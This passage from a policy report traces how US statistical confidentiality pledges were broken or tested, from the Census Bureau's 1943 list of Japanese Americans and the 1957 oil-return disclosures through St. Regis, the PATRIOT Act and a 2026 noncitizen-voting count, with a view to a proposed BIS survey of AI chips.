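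Their reply is convincing about 1942, but it does not give an agency a simple rule. When Prewitt apologised for the Bureau's role, he pointed out that summary data of this sort had since become critical to enforcing voting rights and civil rights. A table of residents by race and block can be used to expose a rigged voting district or to guide a round-up, and withholding it prevents both uses. Anderson and Seltzer admit that "targeting" is hard to define. The issue came back in 2004, when critics learned that the Bureau had supplied Homeland Security with tables on Arab Americans. Summary data can also be used to target businesses, especially in an industry with few sites. An inspector could use a table of AI chips by county to decide where to look, even if it named no owners.

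### The 1943 list

The one documented release of Japanese Americans' names came more than a year after the removals began and covered people on the other side of the country. On 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, whose department included the Secret Service, asked the Commerce Department for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that census officials supplied them seven days later. The Bureau's memos carried the initials "JC", which Anderson and Seltzer identify as Capt's.

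The list contained 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data*. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports that it also gave their employers, which ranged from the Library of Congress to the Japanese imperial army. The last person listed in one section was a young American citizen who worked for the Census Bureau. The two researchers wondered whether his colleagues had thought about leaving him off.

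The Secret Service wanted the list for an investigation into threats against the president. In March 1942, on a train from Los Angeles to the camp at Manzanar, Juichi Uyemoto had reportedly told another passenger that they ought to have the guts to kill Roosevelt. When Morgenthau requested the list seventeen months later, Uyemoto was already in hospital with schizophrenia. The list covered a whole ethnic group living around Washington, although Uyemoto had made the remark in California.

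Unlike the early tabulations, the list was almost certainly legal. Section 1402 was in force, a cabinet member made the request, and both newspapers and researchers describe the release as lawful. The list's connection with "the conduct of the war" looks weak, but the statute let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to comply. It gave the people on the list no right to know or object.

Nobody has established whether the Secret Service put any of them under surveillance, or how often such requests were made. William Seltzer, one of the two researchers, argued that a reply within seven days suggested "a well-established path". Speed alone is weak evidence, since a list of fewer than a hundred people is quick to compile. But the Treasury had used section 1402 to get business mailing lists earlier that year, so its officials knew how to make such a request.

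Some reports seem to go further than the documents. The ADC, an American-Arab civil-rights group, claimed in 2007 that the Census Bureau had also shared the information with the FBI. According to Scientific American, the researchers found references to five later requests from law-enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, but none concerned Japanese Americans. They found no sign that the Bureau had released similar lists for other parts of the country. Because the surviving files are patchy, this is only weak evidence that no other lists were released.

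### Business records under section 1402

War agencies asked for business data far more often than the surviving correspondence suggests. In the Commerce Department's files, Anderson and Seltzer found nine episodes between August 1942 and November 1945 in which the department released confidential business information or agreed to do so. Five concerned mailing lists of company names and addresses, and the other four concerned production figures for individual plants.

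Some of these requests were harmless. In February 1943 the Treasury's war savings staff wanted the addresses of department stores, hat shops and shoe shops to mail them advertisements for war bonds. Commerce replied that the Treasury Secretary had to sign the request himself, but it started preparing the lists before he did. When his letter arrived nearly three weeks later, Commerce answered that it had already sent the lists.

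The War Production Board, which directed industry during the war, asked for much more. On 17 August 1942 its chairman requested "confidential industrial and economic information" held by the Census Bureau, with the details to follow. The Commerce Department forwarded the letter to Capt for action the next day, three days before the formal reply was signed.

The Commerce Department hesitated to release data in only one of the documented cases. In 1945 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, asked for plant data, much of which a business association had collected privately. The department was willing to release what the Census Bureau had gathered itself but reluctant to release the association's figures, because the Bureau might face "severe criticism from the Industry". The Authority withdrew its request. In effect, the department protected a trade association's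 data more carefully than census returns that Congress had once made confidential.

The nine episodes are a minimum. On 14 August 1942 Stuart Rice, who ran the Division of Statistical Standards, wrote to three agencies to complain that they had not sent him the copies of their requests that Executive Order 9157 required. He listed 31 requests made in the 96 days since the order: 26 from the War Production Board, four from the Office of Price Administration and one from the Tariff Commission. We know about these requests only because Rice noticed that the agencies had not reported them. All 31 predate the first of the nine episodes, so the two counts do not overlap.

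Anderson and Seltzer calculate that the same rate over five years would have produced about 600 requests for business data alone. That may be too high, since Rice's figures come from the first months of the war economy, when new agencies were setting up. The estimate also counts only requests, and Rice's letters do not show how many the Census Bureau granted.

Most of the known disclosures served planning or procurement, and businesses seem to have accepted them, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a government uses returns to punish firms. The requests from the Office of Price Administration may be an exception, because that agency regulated the prices businesses could charge. Anderson and Seltzer did not examine the files of the agencies that received the data, so they make no claim about how those agencies used it. The Federal Reports Act, which Congress passed in December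 1942 to govern data sharing more generally, outlasted the war and caused more trouble.

### Denial, apology and the missing files

For decades the Census Bureau gave a much more favorable account of its conduct. A 1988 publication said of Japanese Americans that the War Department "could not obtain their names and addresses from the 1940 census", and gave the confidentiality law as the reason. The passage mentioned neither the block tables nor section 1402. *How the Census Bureau Sent Japanese-Americans to Concentration Camps* (Bovard, 1989), an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted a Bureau spokesman who insisted there had been no breach because the Bureau had not given out names or exact addresses.

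Seltzer and Anderson challenged this account in March 2000, in a conference paper called "After Pearl Harbor". Prewitt responded within days in a message to his staff. He acknowledged that senior census officials had "proactively cooperated with the internment" and that the Bureau had obscured its role for years. He wrote that some of its documents would lead a reader to think it had protected Japanese Americans' civil rights. He apologised on the Bureau's behalf. He left open whether it had illegally released individual records, but said that even if it were proven not to have done so, this would not excuse the harm done by the tables.

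Prewitt also assured his staff that modern safeguards, if the Bureau kept to them, would prevent a repeat. He named stronger confidentiality laws and statistical techniques that stop readers from identifying individuals in a table. Both are improvements, but neither fixes what went wrong in 1942. The 1929 act was a strong law until Congress suspended it, and the block tables worked without identifying anybody.

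Seltzer and Anderson presented the evidence of the 1943 list on 30 March 2007. El Nasser (2007), in *Confidential census info helped put AJAs in camps*, reported that the documents came from Commerce Department archives and Roosevelt's presidential library. Prewitt found the evidence convincing and said it was no longer possible to claim the Bureau had released no individual records. The Bureau's spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the wartime releases were legal and that protections had become far stronger.

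Three months before that paper, Habermann had written that the Bureau "did not violate the confidentiality provisions of the Census law". Anderson and Seltzer's *Rejoinder* (2009) calls this "technically correct but misleading", because section 1402 had changed the law. It credits Kincannon with the first clear statement by a senior census official that the Bureau's own archive contained records of individual-level disclosures. Kincannon made the statement in a footnote after he had left office.

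The two sides still disagreed about why the truth had taken so long to come out. Kincannon blamed poor filing. Much of what survives from the period comes from the personal papers of one deputy director, and he objected that Anderson and Seltzer were treating disorganised archives as evidence of a conspiracy. Anderson and Seltzer denied alleging a cover-up. They thought that officials who had released data against their principles said as little as possible about it, to limit the damage to the statistical system, and that later officials never learned what had happened.

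The surviving files fit both explanations. Anderson and Seltzer found the nine business episodes in the correspondence of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, which they believe is incomplete. Once disclosures became routine, agencies seem to have gone straight to census staff, so the clerk's files would have no record of many requests. In the Budget Bureau's archive, the researchers found no copies of the reports that Executive Order 9157 required, and in Commerce's they found only one. Some census employees had occasionally acknowledged the business disclosures in unpublished papers, while the Census Bureau's leaders went on denying that it had released individual records.

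It is hard to judge any firewall by its reported breaches. If the people who release the data also keep the only record of the releases, and have reason to stay quiet, a lack of reported breaches may just mean that nobody wrote them down. *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022) argues that the Census Bureau still does not properly explain how it used to release individual answers, or when the practice changed.

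## Have enforcement agencies obtained business returns in peacetime?

In the early 1900s, the cabinet withheld companies' census returns from the Bureau of Corporations, but its decision did not settle the law, and a later cabinet could have reversed it. The 1909 act gave census returns legal protection. Other agencies that collected business statistics could still only promise confidentiality, and as the Second World War ended, investigators turned to those agencies for companies' returns.

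### The Federal Reports Act

In December 1942 Congress passed the Federal Reports Act, partly to stop agencies from asking businesses the same questions twice. Budget director Harold Smith had complained that when one agency refused to show another its confidential data, the second had to collect it again. The act let the budget director order agencies to share what they had collected. Staff who received confidential data faced the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as staff who had collected it.

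Under section 4(b), an agency could release totals to another agency. It could also release individual answers if nobody had declared them confidential at the time of collection, if the respondent consented, or if the other agency had authority to collect the same information itself, with criminal penalties for people who refused to supply it.

Federal statisticians thought this last condition covered cases where two survey offices could each compel a factory to report its output, so that one form would serve both. But the condition did not mention statistics. In 1945, as Anderson and Seltzer recount, the Justice Department asked the War Production Board and the Bureau of Mines, an Interior Department agency that collected statistics on oil and minerals, for figures on individual oil companies. It meant to pass them to its Antitrust Division. Justice could claim to meet the condition because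 defying a grand jury subpoena could bring a fine or prison.

Clem Linnenberg of the Division of Statistical Standards studied this claim for his chief, Stuart Rice, and rejected it. He wrote that the Justice Department could at most recommend that a grand jury, which belonged to the court, ask the court for a subpoena. But he concluded that his own office could neither forbid the Bureau of Mines to hand over the data nor order the Justice Department to stop "pestering" it. He suggested persuasion, and said his office could also threaten to withhold approval from the Bureau's future forms, though he did not expect the threat to achieve much.

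After the war, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, adopted the reading that Linnenberg had rejected. Their lawyers argued that because they could subpoena a company's records, they could also read the answers it had given to a statistical office.

Census Bureau returns were safer, because Title 13 protected them regardless of what the Federal Reports Act allowed. When the Munitions Board asked for manufacturers' returns in 1947, the departments agreed that the Bureau would release them only after the firms had waived confidentiality. The Bureau proposed the same answer in 1948, when the tax office asked what the Zigler Canning Company had reported. Charles Sawyer, who had been Commerce Secretary for two months, hesitated before signing the reply and asked his solicitor whether it was "good government practice" to refuse the heads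 of other departments.

The FTC objected too. In 1953 its chairman, Edward Howrey, complained to a committee reviewing the census that the Bureau gave his agency nothing it would not give the general public. The FTC therefore had to collect the same figures again or do without them. The committee answered that the Bureau "cannot grant that wish", but recommended letting companies ask the Bureau in writing to send their answers to another agency.

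### The Bureau of Mines oil returns

The Bureau of Mines had no law like Title 13. Its surveys were voluntary, and companies marked on each form whether the Bureau could disclose their data. If a company ticked "no", the Interior Department promised to keep the company's figures confidential, with an exception for defence agencies but not for the Justice Department.

In late 1956 Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal cut oil supplies to western Europe, and the Eisenhower administration helped the big American oil companies send crude oil there. Petrol prices in the United States jumped in January 1957. At a widely reported Senate hearing, an Interior official said he could do "nothing at all" even if prices rose much further. Interior Secretary Fred Seaton tried to repair the damage by promising Congress to cooperate with the Justice Department's antitrust investigation of the oil industry. Five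 days later Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked Seaton to let the FBI and Justice Department lawyers inspect and copy all of Interior's petroleum files, including those of the Bureau of Mines.

The Bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, objected that companies would stop answering a voluntary survey if they learned that the promise did not bind the Justice Department. Interior backed him and refused the request. In August Brownell made a more modest proposal, under which his staff would study all the records and the two departments would later discuss which ones prosecutors could use. Ankeny objected again, but on 5 September 1957 Interior's acting secretary, Hatfield Chilson, wrote that the department "will be guided by your opinion" and opened the files. Anderson and Seltzer are not surprised by the reversal, because Brownell was Eisenhower's chief adviser on domestic policy and had run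 his election campaign.

In April 1958 the Justice Department asked for copies of particular companies' returns for 1956 and 1957. Ankeny replied that a few firms produced most of the oil, so the statistics would be worthless if even one large company stopped answering. He suggested that prosecutors subpoena the companies instead. The next month a grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for conspiring to raise prices, and the pressure on Ankeny grew. In August Raymond Bowman, who had succeeded Rice, asked both departments to release nothing until they had met him, but the meetings failed.

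In November Bowman's colleague Peyton Stapp accepted that it was too late to stop the release. He wrote that his office had assumed only the Budget Bureau could order releases under section 4(b), but it now appeared that any agency holding the data could release them once the condition about collecting authority was met. Stapp decided not to write to Interior, because a protest would be empty unless his office was willing to overrule Interior, and anything milder would look like consent. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", he wrote, because he feared that companies would stop cooperating with every federal survey.

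Stapp wanted a regulation forbidding agencies to hand over individual reports for law enforcement, regulation or taxation. Elmer Staats, the deputy budget director, doubted that the Budget Bureau had the power to issue one and preferred a policy statement that would discourage such requests. Stapp also asked Interior to insist that prosecutors subpoena the company itself for any record they wanted to use at trial. This would have kept the Bureau's returns out of court, but investigators could still have read them to find out which records to subpoena.

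In February 1960 a judge in Tulsa acquitted the companies as soon as the government had finished presenting its case. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the dispute over the returns came up at the trial. Investigators had been able to read the returns for more than eight months before the indictment, but it is not known whether the returns helped them obtain it. Stapp's fear about cooperation is also hard to test, because officials kept the matter quiet and companies had little chance to react.

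The secrecy also misled later statisticians. Joseph Duncan, who coordinated federal statistics in the 1970s, told the American Statistical Association in 1975 that he did not know of "one instance" in which federal statisticians had broken a confidentiality pledge.

### Why the FTC wanted census forms

While the Justice Department was reading the oil returns, the FTC was trying to get companies' returns from the Census Bureau. Edwin Goldfield handled its requests. He worked at the Bureau from 1940 to 1975 and rose to assistant director, according to the Census Bureau's *Edwin D. Goldfield*. In a 1991 interview that Anderson and Seltzer quote, he recalled FTC staff arriving with a list of companies and asking to see their returns. Goldfield refused and pointed out that the FTC had its own power to demand information. It could copy a blank census form, put its own name at the top and send it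 to any company it liked.

The FTC officials told him this would not work. They said a company would have filled in the census form honestly because of the guarantee of confidentiality. If the FTC asked the same questions, it would be asking the company to testify against itself, and the answers would be less credible. The officials wanted to walk into court and "wave a copy of a census questionnaire".

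If Goldfield remembered correctly, the FTC's staff valued the returns because they believed the promise of confidentiality made them accurate, yet they were asking him to break that promise. But he was recalling his opponents' words more than thirty years later, and his version suits the Census Bureau well. The FTC also had a practical reason for wanting the forms. To calculate a company's market share, it needed company figures that used the same definitions as the census totals, and the company's own accounts often used different ones. The FTC could have wanted the forms for both reasons.

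The officials then learned that the Bureau sent companies a spare blank form and encouraged them to keep a copy of what they had reported. The FTC began to demand these file copies. Several companies resisted, including Beatrice Foods, Borden and St. Regis Paper.

### The St. Regis case

In 1956 the FTC began investigating whether St. Regis had broken antitrust law by buying other companies. It ordered the company to file reports and documents, including its file copies of census returns. In July 1959 the FTC declared St. Regis in default, which carried a penalty of $100 a day, and the government sued to enforce the order and collect the money. By April 1960 St. Regis had handed over everything except the copies of its 1958 census reports. It argued that section 9 of Title 13 protected them.

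Section 9 clearly stopped the Census Bureau from showing the FTC a company's return, but two appeals courts disagreed about whether it also stopped the FTC from getting the same document from the company. In April 1960 the Seventh Circuit ruled for Beatrice Foods, holding that the government had given its word and that the FTC should not "do indirectly that which it cannot do directly". In December the Second Circuit ordered St. Regis to hand over its copies.

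The government was also divided. When the FTC asked the Supreme Court to review the Beatrice Foods ruling, the Solicitor General, who represents the government there, filed a memorandum for the Secretary of Commerce opposing the request (*Federal Trade Commission v. Dilger*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1960). The Court declined to hear that case. It agreed to hear St. Regis to resolve the conflict between the appeals courts, and in March 1961 it suspended the daily penalties until it could rule.

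That June the census director, Richard Scammon, learned that the Antitrust Division was about to subpoena a census file copy from a company in the banana business. He pleaded with the Justice Department to stop, without success. The Solicitor General nonetheless told the Court that file copies should be confidential. He asked the Court to protect only the copies, so that the FTC could still demand the underlying facts and all other company records.

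On 11 December 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC by six votes to three in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States*. Justice Tom Clark, a former attorney general who had once worked in the Antitrust Division, wrote for the majority. He reasoned that section 9 restricted only the officials who received the reports and did not protect copies in a company's files. He added that when Congress wanted to protect similar reports from legal process, it had said so expressly. He also thought the FTC could order a company to supply the same information. He accepted that full and free reporting to the census mattered, but concluded that "we cannot rewrite the Census Act".

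Clark's private papers suggest that the justices were more interested in the company's behaviour than in statistics. Anderson and Seltzer found that seven of the eight pages of his memorandum to his colleagues dealt with St. Regis's obstruction of the investigation and the penalties for it. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that he was undecided about the census copies, but did not think the point "so terribly important". He thought the FTC could find the facts by "spade work", and that a company that wanted to thwart it could destroy its copies. Some companies soon did, so the FTC gained nothing from them and the Census Bureau lost a record that had helped them report consistently from one survey to the next.

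Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Justices Whittaker and Stewart. The census form included a promise to companies that their reports could not be used "for purposes of taxation, investigation, or regulation". Black pointed out that the Census Bureau did none of those things, so the promise was worthless unless it bound the agencies that did. He accused the majority of "picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise".

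Clark interpreted the statute more accurately, but Black was right about what companies had been told. The government's assurances had gone further than the law, as Taft's proclamation had in 1910. Clark remarked that Congress could amend the act, which could protect future returns but would not help a company that had already relied on the form.

### Celler's case against secrecy

The ruling alarmed businesses, and some began to withhold voluntary reports. Members of the House introduced six bills to protect file copies. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, was the bills' main opponent at the hearings, published as the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962). The merger law at issue in the St. Regis investigation bore his name.

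Celler wanted to go further than the Supreme Court. He argued that information in one agency's files should normally be open to any other agency that needed it to enforce the law, and that government departments should not play "blind man's buff" with each other. He said Congress should consider opening the originals at the Census Bureau instead of protecting the copies.

Celler's practical argument was that the government usually has to show each company's market share to prove that a merger harms competition. The published census tables were often too coarse for this. The FTC could run its own survey, but that took time and money, and defendants would attack the results in court. A company could also produce other figures, but these often used different definitions from the census totals, and the trial would become a dispute about statistics. For some markets, Celler said, no other figures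 existed.

He also argued against the claim that confidentiality makes returns more accurate. The law already punished companies for refusing to answer or for lying. He said that supposing they would falsify their figures if other agencies could read them treated reputable businessmen as criminals. Courts relied every day on documents that either side could subpoena, and nobody thought them less reliable for that reason. A company would also find it harder to fool several agencies than one. Law enforcement agencies could already see tax returns, and he saw no reason to give census returns more protection. He cited a recent case in which a dealer's excise tax returns had contradicted the evidence the dealer gave about his profits.

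The comparison with tax returns is weaker than it looks, because a taxpayer knows that he is reporting to an enforcement agency, and the agency has inspectors to check returns. Scammon told the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service that most of the census surveys at stake were voluntary, and that the Bureau had no agents to enforce the compulsory ones. The comparison with subpoenaed documents fails because companies keep invoices and ledgers to run the business, whereas a census return exists only because the government asked for it.

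Census returns can also make poor evidence. Commerce Secretary Luther Hodges said that some companies had to regroup their accounts and estimate figures to fit the census categories. They often used preliminary numbers, and the Bureau encouraged them to let junior staff submit the form without consulting lawyers. Celler found it inconsistent for the department to call the Bureau the nation's "factfinder" and then admit that it relied on estimates. But it can be unfair to use a company's estimate against it, even if the estimate is good enough for a national total.

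Celler's best example was a company he did not name. In January 1962 it asked the Census Bureau for copies of its own past returns, including some filed by firms it had since bought. The Bureau first estimated that the search would cost $500, then refused. An FTC lawyer and an accountant went to Chicago and tried to rebuild the figures from the company's internal reports, which lacked the necessary detail. The FTC feared that the missing detail would jeopardise its whole case, even though the company was willing to cooperate. Scammon replied that the refusal was exceptional, made during a flood of requests just after the St. Regis ruling, and that the Bureau had since gone back to giving companies their own returns on request. The example supports letting companies consent to disclosure, but not opening everyone's returns.

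FTC chairman Paul Rand Dixon wrote that the agency had sent out well over a hundred requests that let companies supply either the figures or photocopies of their census reports, and that, as far as a quick check could show, no company had objected to supplying the copies. He meant this as evidence that the bills were unnecessary. It also suggests that the FTC would lose little if it had to ask permission. Celler answered that a guilty company would not cooperate, and that fewer companies would volunteer once they knew nobody could force them. This loss of cooperation was the real drawback of protecting the copies, and nobody at the hearing estimated its size.

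### The 1962 amendment

The Kennedy administration supported a bill on two conditions. The bill had to protect only "census reports", because the broader wording in some bills, "information, reports, and other data", might have let a company hide its ordinary records from antitrust investigators. It also had to leave companies free to hand over their copies. The Justice Department said it would not object to a bill within those limits. Congress met both conditions, and on 15 October 1962 President Kennedy signed the amendment, which added the rules on file copies that are still in section 9 of Title 13.

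The protection was deliberately narrow. At the hearing, a congressman asked what would happen if a company wrote "see attached sheet" on its file copy. Walter Ryan, then in charge of statistical standards at the Budget Bureau, answered that the sheet would not be protected, because "we are trying to draw a line at some point". His answer does not bind a court, but it suggests that a spreadsheet an employee builds to fill in a return could be subpoenaed, even though the return itself could not.

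The amendment also did not apply to other statistical agencies' surveys. Ewan Clague, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told the committee that his surveys were all voluntary and that Title 13 did not cover them. He hoped courts would extend the same protection to his respondents by analogy. Ryan said the Budget Bureau had considered a law covering all statistical agencies but had put it off to fix the census problem quickly. Congress did not pass such a law for another forty years.

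Anderson and Seltzer observe that once a dispute becomes public, Congress has generally been friendlier to statistical confidentiality than the executive branch or the courts. The two disputes of this period fit that pattern. The oil companies did not learn enough about the Bureau of Mines files to fight for their confidentiality in Congress, and the promise of confidentiality did not hold. After St. Regis, chambers of commerce and dozens of trade associations lobbied Congress, which restored confidentiality within a year. Much of that success came from the respondents' political influence, and the Japanese Americans on the 1943 list had no comparable lobby.

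### The Line of Business survey

The FTC also collected statistics of its own. Since 1947 it had helped produce the Quarterly Financial Report, which gives totals for companies' profits, assets and debts. In the 1970s it added the Line of Business survey, which required several hundred of the largest manufacturers to report sales, costs and profits separately for each industry in which they operated. Ordinary company accounts combined these figures, so outsiders could not tell which parts of a conglomerate were unusually profitable. FTC economists wanted the data for research on competition, but the agency's lawyers could also have used it to choose whom to investigate.

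Many of the companies sued, arguing among other things that dividing shared costs among industries would be expensive and arbitrary. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FTC's power to demand the reports. Two years later Congress wrote a firewall for the survey into the FTC Act. Only designated, sworn FTC staff could examine a company's report, and they could use it only for statistical purposes. They could not disclose identifiable data to other federal agencies. FTC lawyers who wanted information for a case had to get it through the agency's ordinary investigative procedures.

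The FTC's programme is the closest American precedent for a confidential survey run by an agency that also enforces the law, as a BIS survey of AI chips would be. The FTC collected figures for the mid-1970s and abandoned the programme in the 1980s, too soon to test the firewall properly.

The Quarterly Financial Report survived by moving to the Census Bureau in the early 1980s. Congress placed it in Title 13, so section 9 now covers the companies' answers. The Line of Business survey asked for far more sensitive figures, many of which companies had to create specially, so comparing the two doesn't show that a survey does better outside an enforcement agency.

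### The 1991 ruling on energy data

The EIA still had no law like Title 13. When heating oil prices rose sharply in December 1989, and oil prices rose again during the Gulf crisis, the Justice Department investigated oil companies for price-fixing and asked the EIA for data on individual firms. The EIA refused because it considered itself a statistical agency whose company data should not be used for law enforcement. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the Justice Department at first closed its investigation without getting the data.

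The Justice Department then reopened the question and, in March 1991, ruled that the law required the EIA to give any data it collected, including confidential figures on named companies, to any federal agency that requested them for official use. That included the department's own investigators. In 1957 the attorney general had needed another department to accept his view, but this time the department that wanted the data also decided what the law meant. Anderson and Seltzer do not report whether the EIA then handed over any company's returns. The EIA's website listed the ruling as policy until 2005.

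In 2002, CIPSEA addressed the 1991 ruling, but only for data collected under a pledge of confidentiality. Congress left out the troublesome condition in the Federal Reports Act, so an agency's power to subpoena a company no longer entitles it to a return the company filed under such a pledge. The ruling's reasoning could still apply to data the EIA collects without a pledge.

In 2009, Anderson and Seltzer doubted that officials could resist a sustained demand backed by a powerful attorney general, even with CIPSEA. They noted that the office responsible for statistical policy ranks low within OMB. The Bureau of Mines case supports their doubts. A criminal law against disclosing confidential information already existed in 1957, and Stapp presumed it covered the oil returns, but Interior opened the files anyway. CIPSEA's penalties are clearer, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute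 officials who break the law, and in both 1957 and 1991 the department itself had asked for the data.

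## How could the promise be broken or avoided today?

An investigator who wants a protected return today faces a clearer criminal law than the Justice Department did in 1957. In disputes since 2001, officials have mostly worked around Title 13 and CIPSEA instead of openly defying them. They have obtained an exception from Congress, ordered tables instead of names, described a new kind of work as statistical, and changed the staff and methods of the agencies that hold the data.

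### A statute that opens the records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act. Section 508 gave terrorism investigators a way to obtain the records of the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the Education Department's statistical agency. Until then the law had protected those records "without exception", according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group. Seltzer and Anderson point out in *NCES and the Patriot Act* that Congress put the section under the heading "Removing Obstacles to Investigating Terrorism".

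To use section 508, the Attorney General or a senior deputy applies to a judge, who hears only the government's side. The ACLU objected that the judge would have to rely on a mere certification that the records were relevant. Under the current text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, investigators with an order can collect identifiable records, keep them and use them as evidence at trial. NCES says the Attorney General must treat the data as confidential, which is hard to reconcile with showing them to a jury. The section covers everything the Center holds, so, like section 1402 in 1942, it reached answers that people had given under the older promise.

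The same act left Title 13's protections intact. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let investigators obtain "any tangible things" with an order from a secret surveillance court, and the Commerce Department's chief lawyer asked whether this could include census records. The Justice Department's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) concluded that the act did not require the Secretary of Commerce to disclose anything that census law protects. In a passage that the District Sentinel quotes, the lawyers conceded that the plain text "could be read" to conflict with census confidentiality, but thought it better not to read it that way. They contrasted section 215 with section 508, which Congress had re-enacted in 2002 with explicit wording that it applied "notwithstanding" the confidentiality rules.

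Before the 2010 census, a Justice Department official gave members of Congress the same assurance. He wrote that "if Congress intended to override these protections, it would say so clearly and explicitly", according to the Cato Institute's *Census Meets Patriot Act*.

A 1996 immigration law provided that, "notwithstanding any other provision" of federal law, no government body could stop officials from telling the immigration service about a person's status. In 1999 the Justice Department concluded that even this law did not repeal section 9(a) of Title 13. So to open census records, Congress apparently has to name them or the department that holds them, as it did in 1942. A bill that does so will attract attention, and businesses showed after *St. Regis* that a public fight can achieve a lot.

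The executive branch wrote these opinions, so a later Attorney General's lawyers can withdraw them, and the Justice Department ruled against the EIA in 1991. The government did not release the 2010 opinion until 2015, after a four-year lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to KSL's *US legal opinion upheld privacy protections of census data*. The opinions' reasoning also helps CIPSEA respondents less, because CIPSEA yields to later laws that conflict with it.

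### Tables about a small group

In July 2004 the privacy group EPIC published documents about two tables that the Census Bureau had made for customs officials from the 2000 census. The first, from August 2002, listed cities with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry. The second, from December 2003, when the customs service was part of the new Department of Homeland Security, gave counts by ZIP code and divided people into groups such as Egyptian, Iraqi, Lebanese and Syrian.

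Customs officials said they wanted to know which airports needed signs and leaflets in Arabic. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the tables separated Egyptians from Syrians or included ZIP codes. The tables also date from the period when the government was requiring thousands of men from mostly Muslim countries to register with immigration officials.

The Bureau answered that the tables contained no names and that anyone could have obtained the same figures. That is a good defence against a charge of breaking the rules on access and publication. Section 8 also bans using special tables to people's detriment. That ban would have applied if customs officers had used the tables to pick targets, but nobody has shown that they did.

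In August 2004 the Bureau announced that a senior official would have to approve special tables on sensitive groups for law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. The Bureau can still produce these tables with that approval, and a later director can drop the requirement. The rule also does not apply to the Bureau's public tables.

Firms in a concentrated industry have better protection than ethnic groups do, because the Bureau has to withhold a total that would reveal one firm's figure. It can publish a count of 600 Syrian Americans in a ZIP code, because that total doesn't reveal any one person's answers.

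### A wider meaning of "statistical"

On 18 August 2026, the Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* reported that more than 24,000 noncitizens had voted in the 2020 presidential election, which is a crime. President Trump cited the report as proof that he had won, although 24,000 votes spread across the country could not have changed the result.

The Bureau started with a national file of voters and their voting history, bought from Data-Clear, a Virginia company. Its matching system compared each voter's name, date of birth, sex and address with a reference file built largely from Social Security records, then replaced the name with an anonymous key. Federal records about noncitizens, such as green cards, visas and deportation files, carried the same kind of key.

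If a voter's key appeared in any of those records, the analysts looked for evidence that the voter had become a citizen before the election, such as a naturalisation oath, a US birth record or a passport. They counted anyone without such evidence as a noncitizen voter. They excluded about 63,800 voters who had once held green cards but had naturalised before the election. The analysts classified 128 million voters and left 32 million for later.

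Statisticians and election experts doubted the result. According to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), the voter file contained no Social Security numbers, so the system could confuse people with similar names and details. The total is about one voter in 5,300, and an election lawyer told Nissenbaum (2026), in *Experts skewer new Trump administration analysis claiming noncitizens voted in 2020*, that even a very low error rate could account for all of it. A Georgia official added that children who became citizens through their parents may have no certificate to prove it. The Bureau cited a 2014 paper that estimates its matching system's error rate, but gave no error rate for this count.

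Whether the report broke the confidentiality promise does not depend on whether its number is right. The Bureau stated that the team "did not have access to the names of the population analyzed", or to any other identifying information. It rounded the counts and gave Wyoming's only as fewer than 15. The listed sources are a commercial file and other agencies' records, so the count does not appear to use anyone's census answers. Functional separation allows data to move into a statistical agency, as it did here, and a count of alleged offenders that names nobody fits CIPSEA's definition of a statistical purpose.

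The American Statistical Association, the main professional body for US statisticians, nevertheless said the work had a non-statistical purpose and was contrary to the law and the Bureau's mission. It demanded that the Bureau take the report down and renounce it. The association's best argument is about quality, since the law behind the Trust Regulation requires accurate and objective statistics. The Bureau's own standards also call for measures of uncertainty and enough documentation for others to replicate the work.

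The association also quoted section 9, which lets the Bureau use information only for the statistical purposes "for which" it received it, not for just any statistical purpose. NPR reports that the Bureau sought the voter file in 2024 to improve its surveys and the census, and Data-Clear's president said the contract documents did not mention noncitizen voting. But a court might decide that section 9 does not protect a file bought from a company.

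The Bureau based its authority on section 101 of Title 13, which lets the Secretary of Commerce collect statistics on crime. Oversight Democrats (2026), the minority members of a House committee, replied that section 101 covers only information collected in the census taken every ten years and does not allow the Bureau to merge outside files and draw conclusions from them. Their argument about timing is weak, because section 101 also provides for annual crime statistics. Their argument about method is stronger, because a power to compile crime statistics does not obviously include a power to decide from matched files who committed a crime. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, found no precedent for the Bureau studying the eligibility of individual voters in a particular election.

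Within days, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, wrote to the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, to request "all the identifying information" behind the 400 alleged noncitizen voters in his state, so that his office could investigate. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The hunt for noncitizen voters in Georgia yields few results* (2026) reports that Raffensperger's own review found about 430 possible noncitizens who had voted at any time in the past thirty years. The article mentions no reply from the Bureau.

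The Bureau assigned the keys, so it could presumably trace them back to names. But if section 9 protects these records, the Bureau has to refuse a state investigator, because none of the section's exceptions covers one. Georgia then cannot check the federal government's accusation against 400 of its voters. CREW (2026), a watchdog group, sued in September for the records behind the administration's noncitizen voting figures.

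There is no public evidence that prosecutors have received names from the Census Bureau, but they have another source in the Department of Homeland Security. In August it told its immigration staff to draw up lists of suspected noncitizen voters, and the Justice Department has since brought more than 100 cases, according to Arab News' *Lawsuit seeks to block Trump administration effort to find noncitizen voters*.

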